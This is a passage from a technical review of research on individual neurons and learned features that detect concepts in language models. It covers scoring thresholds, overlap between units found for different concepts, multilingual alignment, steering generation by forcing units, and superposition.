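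### Newer evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have tested the 2020 correlation on newer language models. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) makes the nearest comparison, but it instead measures the share of neurons that several languages have in common. Across several model families, models with a larger share tend to score better on two multilingual benchmarks, MMMLU and MGSM. This pattern is similar to the 2020 correlation, though better training could produce both the shared neurons and the higher scores.

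In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of separately trained models, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and counted the neurons that were each other's best match when both models processed the same text. The number of matches closely followed a power law in the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 and an $R^2$ around 0.99. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons does not by itself explain the growth.

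Dravid and colleagues did not compare their counts with benchmark scores. If they had, they would almost certainly have found a strong positive correlation, since larger models in a family usually score higher and have more matching neurons. With an exponent below 1, the *share* of neurons that match falls as models grow, so the same data would show a negative correlation between share and score. Correlations across models of different sizes are therefore weak evidence that the count tracks performance, and a better test would compare models of equal size.

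### A fair test

Establishing whether the count tracks benchmark performance mainly requires more models. With 20 independent models, an $r^2$ of 0.833 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.93. Models from one family are not independent, so the 20 should come from many families. One could then choose the thresholds on some families and use them to compute the correlation on the rest.

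Results may vary between model families. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) covers 17 language models, and most of its main findings depend on model size, family, or the rule for selecting neurons. For example, under one selection rule, no neurons had a bell-shaped response to numbers. Under a less restrictive rule, such neurons were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families but rare in Qwen.

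Relying on one measure is also risky for image networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests how often eight measures wrongly predict which of two networks has the larger generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. None of the eight was reliable in every setting. The best measure for one type of network was still wrong for 16% of pairs.

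To separate the count from model size, a test would also need models that share a design and training data but differ in performance. Morcos and colleagues ran such a test on another internal measure, how well a network keeps its accuracy as more of its units are removed. They trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of training settings, and the measure had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Nobody has tested the concept count this way. Training 192 language models would take far more compute than training small image networks, but a first test could use small language models.

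The benchmark scores should all come from the same evaluation set and the same fine-tuning procedure. The analysis should report separate correlations, with their signs, for sense and homograph concepts. The count should also predict benchmark performance better than simpler measures do, including the logarithm of the parameter count, the number of units, and how well each model predicts ordinary text. The last is a particularly demanding comparison because it is easy to measure and needs neither labelled sentences nor a threshold.

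## Repeating the search on other data, languages and training stages

The 2020 counts used English Wikipedia sentences and fully trained models. If searching with different sentences found quite different units, a count would depend on the sentences as much as on the model. Since 2020, researchers have rerun the search on generated sentences, translations, and models at earlier stages of training.

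### New sentences for the same concepts

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how stable the results are in a pilot on GPT-2, reported in *ExpertLens*. That paper is the retitled journal version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, with some new content. They used the words from 50 word pairs and had language models write the example sentences. They resampled the sentences eight times, varied the number of positives from 100 to 500, and tried three text generators. The sets of expert units overlapped by about 0.8 between versions of the data.

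Overlap again means the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both sets, so two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their units. That is a good result for anyone who works with whole sets of units, but it is less informative about the 2020 count, which uses only the best unit's score. If that score fell from 0.998 to 0.996, the concept would no longer count as acquired, even if nearly all the expert units stayed the same.

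The 2020 results also include an incidental test of changing the negative sentences. The sense and homograph concepts for "chair" as a professorship take their positives from the same labelled sentences and differ only in their negatives. In RoBERTa large, the top 1% of units for these two concepts have an overlap of 0.575, which means they share 73% of their units and about 600 of the 2,212 change. For "suspension" as a temporary stop, the overlap is 0.522, or 69% of units shared.

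Suau and colleagues find it interesting that the homograph concept ranks so close to its sense concept, and the overlap is far above chance. But more than a quarter of the top units are there because of the choice of negatives. Some of them are presumably units for the word "chair", which rank near the top when the negatives are random sentences and drop when every sentence contains the word.

Changing the type of text can disrupt the results even more. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT unit in each of several datasets. The top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious pattern, as if the unit encoded a single simple concept, but the same unit's top sentences in another dataset had a different pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's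 vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommend testing any claim about a unit on several datasets.

This is consistent with the pilot, because Fedzechkina's group looked for units that respond to a given concept, while Bolukbasi's group looked for whatever activates a given unit. A unit that responds to both chairs and volcanic eruptions would turn up in every new search for "chair", because new sentences about chairs don't mention eruptions any more often than the old ones did. The search can therefore be very stable and still return units whose apparent concept changes with the text.

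### Units that several concepts share

Suau and colleagues used the same measure, which they call *concept overlap*, to compare the top 1% of units for two different concepts. The table lists the five nearest concepts to each sense of "chair" in RoBERTa large, including homograph concepts. The last column shows the share of top units that the two concepts have in common, calculated from the overlap.

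| Query | Nearest concepts | Overlap | Units in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chair, the seat | table (furniture) | 0.458 | 63% |
| | bed | 0.361 | 53% |
| | cup | 0.341 | 51% |
| | table (furniture) against table (data) | 0.336 | 50% |
| | floor | 0.328 | 49% |
| chair, the professorship | professorship against seat | 0.575 | 73% |
| | fellow | 0.371 | 54% |
| | director | 0.297 | 46% |
| | administration | 0.243 | 39% |
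| | member | 0.241 | 39% |

The neighbours are mostly sensible, though cups and floors relate more to where chairs stand than to what a chair is. The neighbours of "fellow" fit less well than they seem to, because its key belongs to the WordNet sense "a friend who is frequently in the company of another", which has little to do with universities. Some of OneSec's sentences about fellows of colleges are probably mislabelled.

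Suau and colleagues suggest using the overlap between concepts' top units to explain concepts that have no name yet. For example, one could collect the sentences on which a dialogue system fails, treat them as positive examples of a new concept, and see which known concepts share its top units. The list of known concepts, which here consists of nouns, would limit the explanation.

Because of these overlaps, 212 acquired concepts may correspond to fewer than 212 separate detectors. A concept counts as acquired if at least one unit is above the threshold for it, and the same unit can count for two concepts.

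At the 1% level, concepts must share units, because the average unit is in the top 1% for about 16 of the 1,641 concepts. The sets are far smaller at the strict thresholds, so concepts don't have to share units, but one unit can still pass the test for several concepts. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to several unrelated nouns, each with 1,000 positives. If the 1,000 negatives for one noun come evenly from the other 1,343 sense concepts, each further noun that activates the unit puts about 0.74 negative sentences among the positives. Each negative sentence there lowers the average precision (AP) by about 0.001, so the expected score stays at or above 0.997 with up to three such sentences. The unit could therefore pass for about five nouns.

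In this extreme case, the 202 sense concepts that GPT-2 large acquired would need only about 40 units, compared with 202 if each concept had its own best unit. A single unit could meet a threshold of 0.95 for about 70 nouns, so the number of detectors is even less certain when concepts are counted at lower thresholds. In real models, concepts are probably spread less evenly across units, and related nouns such as "chair" and "table" probably share a unit more often than unrelated ones.

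Nobody appears to have published how many different units there are among the best units for each concept. The search already computes the AP of every unit for every concept, so this number would be easy to work out. Reporting it next to the number of acquired concepts would show whether a model has many detectors or a few that each detect many concepts.

### Overlap and human judgement

Fedzechkina and colleagues used Pythia models for the main part of their study, comparing the overlap between two words' expert units with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation across word pairs was 0.70 in the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 in the 1-billion model and 0.79 in the 12-billion model. The correlation between different people's ratings is 0.84. Word embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed vector, had a correlation of at most 0.25 with people's ratings.

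The units that the search finds for a word therefore reflect much of what people associate with it. This is stronger evidence than the neighbours of "chair", which are two hand-picked examples. It also shows that the sets of units contain more than spelling detectors, since "cat" and "dog" are related but not spelled alike.

The ratings come from MEN, a dataset of 3,000 word pairs that Bruni, Tran and Baroni describe in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (2014). Raters saw two word pairs at a time and picked the more closely related one. The scores measure relatedness, which is broader than similarity. For example, a car and a garage are closely related but not much alike. A unit that responds to a general subject can therefore help match these ratings as much as a unit that responds to a specific meaning.

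The human figure of 0.84 needs some explanation too. Each rater saw different pairs, so Bruni and colleagues could not compute ordinary agreement between raters. Two of them instead rated all the pairs themselves. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, and the average of the two had a correlation of 0.84 with the crowd's scores. If both were equally close to the crowd, the correlation for one of them alone would be about

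$$0.84 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.68}{2}} = 0.77.$$

By this estimate, the two larger Pythia models agree with the crowd about as closely as one careful person does. *ExpertLens* claims to match the level of agreement between humans, which is fair by this estimate but slightly overstated when compared with 0.84.

The comparison with word embeddings is less convincing. In *Don't count, predict!* (2014), Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski reported a correlation of about 0.80 on MEN for word vectors trained to predict a word from its neighbours. The embeddings in this comparison reached at most 0.25, which must therefore reflect the particular embeddings used, presumably ones taken from a language model's input layer. The expert units do much better than those embeddings, but no better than good word vectors from 2014. The journal version reports that the expert units also beat features from sparse autoencoders,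 which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features.

Model size made little difference to the correlation. The largest Pythia model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its correlation is only 0.09 higher. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that the task may be too simple to tell the models apart. By contrast, the 2020 count of sense concepts was eight times as high for GPT-2 large as for GPT-2 small. A model can apparently have sensibly organised expert units long before it has any that pass a threshold of 0.997.

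### What a threshold of 0.5 lets through

The threshold explains some of this difference. Fedzechkina and colleagues counted a unit as an expert if its AP was at least 0.5, when chance would give about 0.29. For random rankings of their 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, AP has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a unit can't reach 0.5 by luck, even among more than a million units.

The requirement is still modest. The table describes three units that are either on or off in each sentence. All three reach exactly 0.5 if ties count as a single step of the curve. The last column shows what the same units would score with 100 positives instead of 400.

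| On for this share of positives | On for this share of negatives | AP with 400 positives | AP with 100 positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | none | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The unit in the bottom row is on in 400 sentences with the concept and 400 without it. Few people would call it a detector, though it carries some information about the concept. The unit in the top row is never on in sentences without the concept but misses 70% of those with it, as a unit for the plural "cats" might in a search for "cat".

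Suppose a unit is on for every mention of an animal, and 50 of the 1,000 negatives for "cat" mention some other animal. Its AP for "cat" is then 400/450, or 0.89, so it counts as an expert for "cat" at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The same is true for "dog", "horse" and "cow", so all these words would share the unit. Such sharing is probably a large part of why overlap agrees with human ratings. It helps in measuring relatedness but is a serious problem for counting concepts, because one animal unit would add many concepts to the model's total.

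None of the three units in the table would pass with 100 positives. Comparing expert sets between concepts requires the same numbers of sentences for each concept. Fedzechkina and colleagues kept the numbers equal in their main study, but Suau and colleagues did not in theirs.

### Categories and their members

Fedzechkina and colleagues also tested whether the units reflect categories. They took the expert units shared by members of a category, such as "dog", "cat" and other animals, and computed the percentage that are also experts for the category word, "animal". If the model groups dogs and cats as animals, this percentage should be high.

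A high percentage could also come from units that are experts for almost everything, so they computed two baselines. In one, they gave each category word a random list of members, for example "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red" for "animal". In the other, they gave it the members of another category, such as "sock", "shirt", "jeans" and "jacket". The second baseline is more demanding because items of clothing share many units. The percentage for the real categories was significantly higher than for either baseline (p < 0.001). Random assignment sometimes produced a correct pairing, which raised the baselines slightly, so the true difference is, if anything, larger.

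Both baselines use mostly unrelated words, however, so they can't distinguish a category word from a word on the same subject. "Zoo" or "vet" might share as many units with "dog" and "cat" as "animal" does. Using such words in the baselines would be a harder test of whether the model represents the hierarchy itself.

The overlaps between individual pairs of words give some reason for doubt. "Vehicle" overlaps with each of its members, but less than "motorcycle" and "bicycle" overlap with each other, and "animal" shows the same pattern with "dog" and "cat". Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that two members of a category may occur in more similar contexts than a member and the category word do. The number of expert units may also matter. If "vehicle" has 100 expert units and "motorcycle" has 200, their overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even if every unit for "vehicle" is also one for "motorcycle".

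These patterns were much the same in the smaller Pythia models, though some categories had more structure than others at every size.

### Changes during training

Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many points in its training, known as checkpoints. By about step 4,000 of 143,000, the category structure had settled into roughly its final form. The division of expert units between the attention modules and the MLPs settled at about the same time.

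The individual units in each concept's expert set took longer to stabilize. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much each set overlapped with the same concept's set at the next checkpoint. The overlap was low in all model sizes up to step 36,000, a quarter of the way through training. They take this as a sign that the models had not yet acquired semantic knowledge, which seems inconsistent with their own finding that categories had formed by step 4,000.

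A better explanation may be that the overlap between concepts settles before the experts for each concept do. For example, "dog" and "cat" can share half of their experts at each of two checkpoints even if most of those experts change between the checkpoints.

The higher the AP threshold, the more checkpoints passed before a concept's expert set stopped changing much. Expert sets become more stable partly because the training procedure makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights as it nears the end. That doesn't explain why sets at higher thresholds settle later, but set size may contribute. Fewer units pass a higher threshold, and losing one unit out of five changes a set more than losing one out of five hundred.

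If the best detectors do form late, a count at 0.997 partly measures how long a model has trained. The ten models in the 2020 comparison differed in how long they trained. RoBERTa trained on far more text than BERT, which may partly explain the higher count of its large version. Counting concepts at successive Pythia checkpoints would show how much the number grows with training when the architecture and data source stay the same.

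### The same concept in several languages

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) applied the search to languages. They treated each language as a concept, using German sentences, for example, as the positives and sentences in other languages as the negatives. They found units specific to each of six languages, with less than 5% overlap between languages. They also kept the units with the lowest AP, which include units the 2020 search misses because their activation drops when the language appears.

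Riemenschneider and Frank looked instead for units that detect the same concept in any language. For each of 200 senses, such as "house" and "earthquake", they used 100 to 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences in English, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They scored only the units in the MLPs.

To follow the units through pretraining, the researchers needed multilingual models with public checkpoints. BLOOM was the only recent family that had them, so they used its versions with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. BLOOM has few checkpoints, so they also trained their own model of about 257 million parameters on 16 languages and saved checkpoints much more often.

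For each concept and language, the search gives a list with one AP per unit. Riemenschneider and Frank computed the correlation between the lists for two languages. It is high if the units that detect "earthquake" well in English also do so in Spanish. They then averaged the correlations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ over concepts with Fisher's transformation,

$$\bar r = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{artanh}(r_i)\right),$$

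which gives more weight to values near 1. For example, 0.2 and 0.9 average to 0.68 instead of 0.55. Riemenschneider and Frank warn that the result is an indicator of alignment and no longer a correlation in the strict sense.

In the smaller BLOOM model, the alignment between languages was fairly weak at step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000. The paper attributes this to compression, in which a model with limited capacity starts with separate representations for "house" and "casa" and later merges them to save space. The rise in alignment fits this explanation but doesn't establish the cause.

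The result does bear on the main objection to the sense count, which is that a unit can pass by responding to a word's spelling. A unit that responds only to the letters of "chair" would miss both senses in Spanish, where the seat is a "silla" and the professorship is a "cátedra". A unit that scores well for the same concept in many languages must group words by something closer to meaning, even if it only responds to a list of translations. The count could take this into account by requiring the same unit to pass the threshold in several languages. The published alignment is not such a count, because it covers all units, and most of them are far from passing any strict threshold.

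Factors other than the concept can also produce alignment. The sentences in each language are translations of the same English originals, so any accidental difference between positives and negatives carries over to every language. If the positives are longer in English, they will tend to be longer in Hindi too. Names and numbers often stay the same in translation, particularly between languages with the same script. Measuring the correlation between *different* concepts in two languages, such as "house" in English and "earthquake" in Spanish, would show how high the alignment gets without a shared concept.

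Script did make a difference. Languages that share a script formed small clusters, such as Assamese with Bengali and Hindi with Marathi, and languages written in the Latin alphabet aligned more with each other than with the rest. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to one language family, also aligned closely. Shared pieces of words can't explain this, because each of the four has its own script.

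Riemenschneider and Frank place the shared concept units mainly in the middle layers. In a separate experiment that supports this, they trained a classifier to identify the language of a sentence from the model's internal vector at one random token. In the smaller BLOOM model at step 1,000, the classifier worked well in every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. Accuracy rose up to layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered toward the end of the network, where the model has to produce a word in the right language. Kojima and colleagues found their language-specific units mostly in the first and last few layers. The two studies agree well about the middle and last layers, but less well about the first, where the classifier often got the language wrong.

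## What happens when the found units are switched on

The evidence so far comes from recording a unit's values while the model processes text. A high score shows that these values carry information about a concept, but not that the rest of the model uses it. A unit could detect "chair" perfectly but have outgoing weights too small to affect anything after it. Testing whether the unit matters requires changing its value and seeing what the model writes.

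*From Observation to Intervention*, by Engmann, Adriano and Giese, points out that interpretability research often skips this step. The paper objects to drawing conclusions about interventions from statistics that only describe a model's normal behaviour. (It studies mixture-of-experts models, where an "expert" is a whole subnetwork, not a single unit.) Suau and colleagues did intervene in 2020. They called their expert units causal because switching on the top 50 units for "football" made GPT-2 large continue their paper's abstract with a passage about coaches and shooting skills.

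### Holding units at a fixed value

The follow-up describes the intervention in more detail. Suau and colleagues rank all units by average precision (AP) for a concept and take the top $k$. They then replace each of these units' outputs with a constant, the unit's average response to the positive sentences:

$$z^m_t := \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i:\,b_i=1} u^m_i \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ and every unit } m \text{ in the top } k.$$

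Here $b_i = 1$ marks the $N^+$ positive sentences, and $u^m_i$ is the unit's highest value in sentence $i$, so the constant is the average of these peaks over the positive sentences. A unit for birds would normally peak at "sparrow" and drop a few words later, but the intervention holds it at the average peak throughout the text. Ordinary text doesn't mention a bird at every word, so a large $k$ puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

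Suau and colleagues justify the method with the formula

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x),$$

where $x$ is a text and $c$ a concept. The factor $p(x)$ favours fluent text, and $p(c \mid x)$ favours text that contains the concept. Their hypothesis is that the expert units already supply the second factor, so that forcing more of them strengthens it. The formula itself is no evidence for this, since it is Bayes' rule and holds whatever the units do. But the hypothesis does predict that the concept should become stronger as $k$ grows, until the text stops being fluent.

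The sentences that GPT-2 large wrote after "Once upon a time" follow this pattern for "bird".

| Units forced | Share of all units | Content of the continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | a friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | 0.010% | valuable treasures and a horse |
| 60 | 0.014% | an invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | 0.019% | ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings" |
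| 200 | 0.048% | birds chasing, then the word "bird" over and over |

Switching on units for the two senses of "lead" also produced different texts. With 50 units for the advantage in a race, the model generated a passage about a competitor who started at the front and rose to the podium, and with 100 units for the metal, it generated one about nickel, zinc and copper. Neither passage contains the word "lead", and Suau and colleagues conclude that the intervention works through the word's meaning. But units for sport and for metallurgy would have the same effect, so the examples don't show whether the units encode a word's sense or the subject of the text.

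Forcing sometimes fails. For one sense of "work", whose best unit has an AP of only 0.851, forcing 40 units produced a rambling passage about a palace and a museum, 70 produced broken sentences, and 100 produced mostly the word "work". The successful examples include "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", whose best units all have an AP above 0.998. This pattern would be expected if units that detect a concept well also control it well, but a handful of concepts with one text each can't establish that. A proper test would score the generated text for all 1,344 sense concepts and compare the results with the best units' APs.

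### Equal use of "he" and "she"

The experiment with the most data concerns gender in GPT-2 medium. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior desired that", which gives 1,037 contexts. For each context and each value of $k$, they generated 100 continuations and estimated

$$\Delta p = p(\text{she, her}) - p(\text{he, his}).$$

They then looked for the $k$ at which $\Delta p$ reaches zero, which they call the parity point. Forcing units for "woman" moves a context that favours "he" towards parity, and forcing units for "man" does the same for a context that favours "she".

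All contexts reached parity. The median number of units needed was 15.3 for "woman" and 3.85 for "man", out of 221,184. Only whole units can be forced, so the fractions presumably come from interpolating between tested values of $k$. Stereotyped contexts needed the most units. For "man", 16 contexts needed more than 20 units, and 15 of them were about nurses. For "woman", 38 contexts needed more than 20, including several about warriors, priests and footballers. Averaged by occupation, the number of units needed correlated with the model's original bias, at −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man".

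Suau and colleagues compared the method with two others. FUDGE adjusts the model's output probabilities using a separately trained network. PPLM-BoW uses gradients to shift the model's internal values towards a list of words. The table gives the median perplexity of the text at parity. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, so lower values usually mean more natural text.

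| Method | Forcing towards "woman" | Forcing towards "man" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours the expert units. The search for those units used hundreds of example sentences, while each of the other methods used a one-word list, "woman" or "man", and default settings. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that longer lists might have helped the other methods.

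At parity, the expert units hardly made the words "woman" and "man" more frequent, even in contexts that needed strong forcing. FUDGE reached parity only when it produced these words with a probability above 0.9. With the expert units on, the model seems to have continued the text as if it were already about a woman. If the units simply pushed the model to write the word they detect, "woman" should have become common well before "she" did.

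This is good evidence that later layers respond to the units' values. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because the intervention holds the units at values they would rarely keep for long. The results also depend on $k$. Fedzechkina and colleagues considered switching on the units that "animal" and "dog" share and reading what the model wrote. They left forcing out of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* because the choice of $k$ affected both the quality of the text and the strength of the concept in preliminary runs, and because they had no clear prediction of what shared units should produce. The agreement they report between unit overlap and human ratings therefore concerns detection only.

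### Whether the ranking matters

To check whether holding any 30 units at high values would change the text, Suau and colleagues forced the top 30 units, then the next 30, and so on down the ranking, as well as ten random groups of 30. They measured the probability of "he" after "The nurse said that" when forcing units for "man", and the probability of "she" after "The doctor said that" when forcing units for "woman".

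In both cases the top 30 units had the largest effect, and lower-ranked groups tended to have smaller effects. This is the most direct support for using AP to choose units, since the groups differ only in their rank. But it comes from two prompts and one pair of closely related concepts.

The decline was uneven, with the probability rising again for ranks 121 to 150 with "man" and for ranks 91 to 120 with "woman". Suau and colleagues suggest that some units that control the concept well may be missing from the top 30, or that units may work in combinations, which a ranking of single units can't capture. The rises could also be noise. If each probability comes from 100 continuations, as in the parity experiment, its standard error is up to 0.05. Repeating the experiment with more continuations would show whether the rises are real, and trying other prompts would show whether the same groups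 stand out.

The random groups are also an easy comparison to beat. A random unit has about the same values with and without the concept, so setting it to its average on positive sentences adds no information about the concept. A harder control would force the top 30 units for an unrelated concept, such as "bird", and check that "she" does not become more common. One could also choose 30 units by their measured effect on the pronoun and count how many are also in the top 30 by AP.

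### Why zeroing the units doesn't remove the concept

Suau and colleagues write that expert units are useful "to *induce* a concept, but not to *remove* it." They tried setting the units to zero, which should stop the model from writing about a concept if it depends on them, and found that this was not effective. They mention the result briefly among the limitations, without figures, so readers can't tell how many units or concepts they tried.

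Redundancy would explain the difference. Suppose 50 units each add 1 to a later sum when the text is about birds and 0 otherwise, and the model writes about birds if the sum is at least 10. Forcing 15 of these units on in a text about something else gives a sum of 15, so the model writes about birds. Setting the same 15 to zero in a text about birds leaves a sum of 35, so the model still writes about birds. It would stop only if at least 41 of the 50 were set to zero. Such redundancy is plausible, since a typical sense concept in RoBERTa large has several good detectors. A model can also pick up "sparrow" from the prompt through attention, without using the zeroed units.

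Setting a unit to 0 is also a much smaller intervention than forcing it on, even without redundancy. A unit might be near 0 on nineteen tokens of a sentence and reach 8 on the twentieth, the word "bird". Forcing it to 8 throughout the sentence greatly changes its value on nineteen tokens, but setting it to 0 does so on only one.

Setting a unit to 0 also doesn't always turn it off. It more or less does in layer B, the wide middle of the MLP, because the nonlinear function that follows turns 0 into 0. The outputs of the other three layers have no such natural "off" value. If one of their units is usually around 2 and falls to 1 on texts without birds, setting it to 0 takes it outside its normal range. Replacing each unit's value with its average on the *negative* sentences would be a fairer counterpart to forcing, and would make it easier to tell redundancy from a badly chosen "off" value.

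Until someone separates these explanations, the experiments show only that raising the top units for a concept together is enough to bring that concept into the text, at least for some concepts. They don't show that those units are necessary or that the concept is stored in them. Removing single units from image networks gave some evidence of necessity, but the 2020 and 2022 experiments provide no comparable evidence for language models.

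The failure of zeroing mattered in practice because one obvious use for the method is to suppress unwanted text, such as aggressive language. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues returned to this problem in 2024 with *Whispering Experts*, which deals with toxic language. They dampen the units that distinguish toxic sentences from others, and the better a unit distinguishes them, the more strongly they dampen it. This also weakens the less accurate detectors, which stay active when only the best few are zeroed. Dampening reduces toxic output, but that result doesn't show how the units act. They might produce toxic wording directly, or they might detect that the prompt is toxic, in which case dampening them would make the model continue as if the prompt had been milder.

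### Detecting a concept and producing it

An autoregressive model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own output, so words about football make more words about football likely. Suau and colleagues rely on this link when they describe forcing as simulating the presence of a concept in the input. But later work suggests that the units that detect "bird" in the input are usually not the ones that make "bird" the next word.

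The most detailed study is by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. It concerns the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two sizes of Gemma 2, a model family from Google, and not single neurons. For each feature, they first compute which 20 tokens it most promotes, by projecting the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream onto the model's vocabulary. Two scores then use this list:

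- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature which are also on the list.
- The *output score* measures what happens when they strongly amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". If the best-placed token on the list has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$ with and without the amplification and take the difference.

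They sampled 100 features from every layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger one. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and features in between scored low on both. Very few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 responds to "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it moderately, it had no clear effect. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

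The definitions explain part of this split. A feature scores high on both measures only if it promotes the same tokens that activate it, and words seldom follow themselves. A feature that responds to "primary" and promotes "school" makes a sensible connection, but its input score would be low. The output score also looks only at the next token, which favours late layers because they influence that token most directly. Still, Arad and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar split among ordinary neurons, where those that promote particular tokens appear after about the midpoint of the model's depth.

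Selecting features by output score improved steering. The generated texts contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list before selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether a steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction.

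| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered result with the published one. Relative to their own rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. It did so without considering which inputs activate a feature, and they conclude that activations are poor predictors of which features steer well.

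This seems to contradict the top-30 experiment, in which the units that best detected a concept were also the best at controlling it. The results are easier to reconcile if forcing works mainly through the input side. Thirty units that all detect "woman" can together lead later layers to process the text as being about a woman, and the model then predicts "she" as it predicts "school" after "primary". A single early feature may be too weak to have this effect. Arad and colleagues also score a feature only on producing tokens from its own list, while Suau and colleagues counted pronouns, which need not be among the tokens that the units promote.

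In GPT-2 large, early layers acquire the most sense concepts, and early layers are where Arad and colleagues found features that detect a concept without directly producing it. Many of the units behind the 2020 count may therefore do the same. In OPT, most of the neurons that detect particular tokens even make the model less likely to produce those tokens. Nobody appears to have computed an output score for the best unit of each concept in the ten models, which would show how many of them detect a concept without directly producing it and would take only one extra run of the model per unit.

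Two papers from 2026 are consistent with detection and control being separate properties. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an SAE feature for regret and mourning that activates on suitable text and, when amplified, makes the output sadder whatever the tone of the prompt. But it also reports many features that neither activate nor steer as their labels suggest. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether more interpretable ones steer better. Across all 90 SAEs, the 2025 preprint reports a rank correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and steering gain (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). This means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better slightly less than half the time.

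To find the units a model uses, one can select them by their effect on its output from the start. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to an output. They find that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Single neurons can therefore be useful for explaining what a model does, even though one neuron rarely stands for one concept. It is still unknown how many of the neurons selected this way would also rank high by AP. Finding out would tell us more about the 2020 search than another forcing experiment with hand-picked prompts.

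## Counting concepts with groups of neurons and learned features

A search that scores neurons one at a time misses any concept that a model encodes only in a combination of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network has more of these directions than dimensions, which is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. If the superposition hypothesis is true, a model would encode many concepts only in combinations of neurons.

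### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a model has only two neurons and stores three concepts, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. The last column of the table gives the reading along C's direction, which is −0.5 times neuron 1 minus 0.87 times neuron 2.

| Concept in the sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
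| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is highest for A and neuron 2 is highest for B, so the 2020 search would find both concepts. It would miss C, which comes last on neuron 2 and ties for last on neuron 1, even though the right mix of the two neurons detects C perfectly.

Searching for low values as well as high ones would make C detectable here, but it would not be enough for five concepts spaced 72 degrees apart. If the first concept lies along neuron 1, such a search of the two neurons cleanly detects only three of the five. Each concept's own direction still gives a reading of 1 for that concept and at most 0.31 for any other.

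Sharing neurons weakens the readings when concepts occur together. If a sentence contains both A and B and their values are added, the neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for A and B both fall from 1 to 0.5. Sharing therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, such as professorships and volcanic eruptions.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

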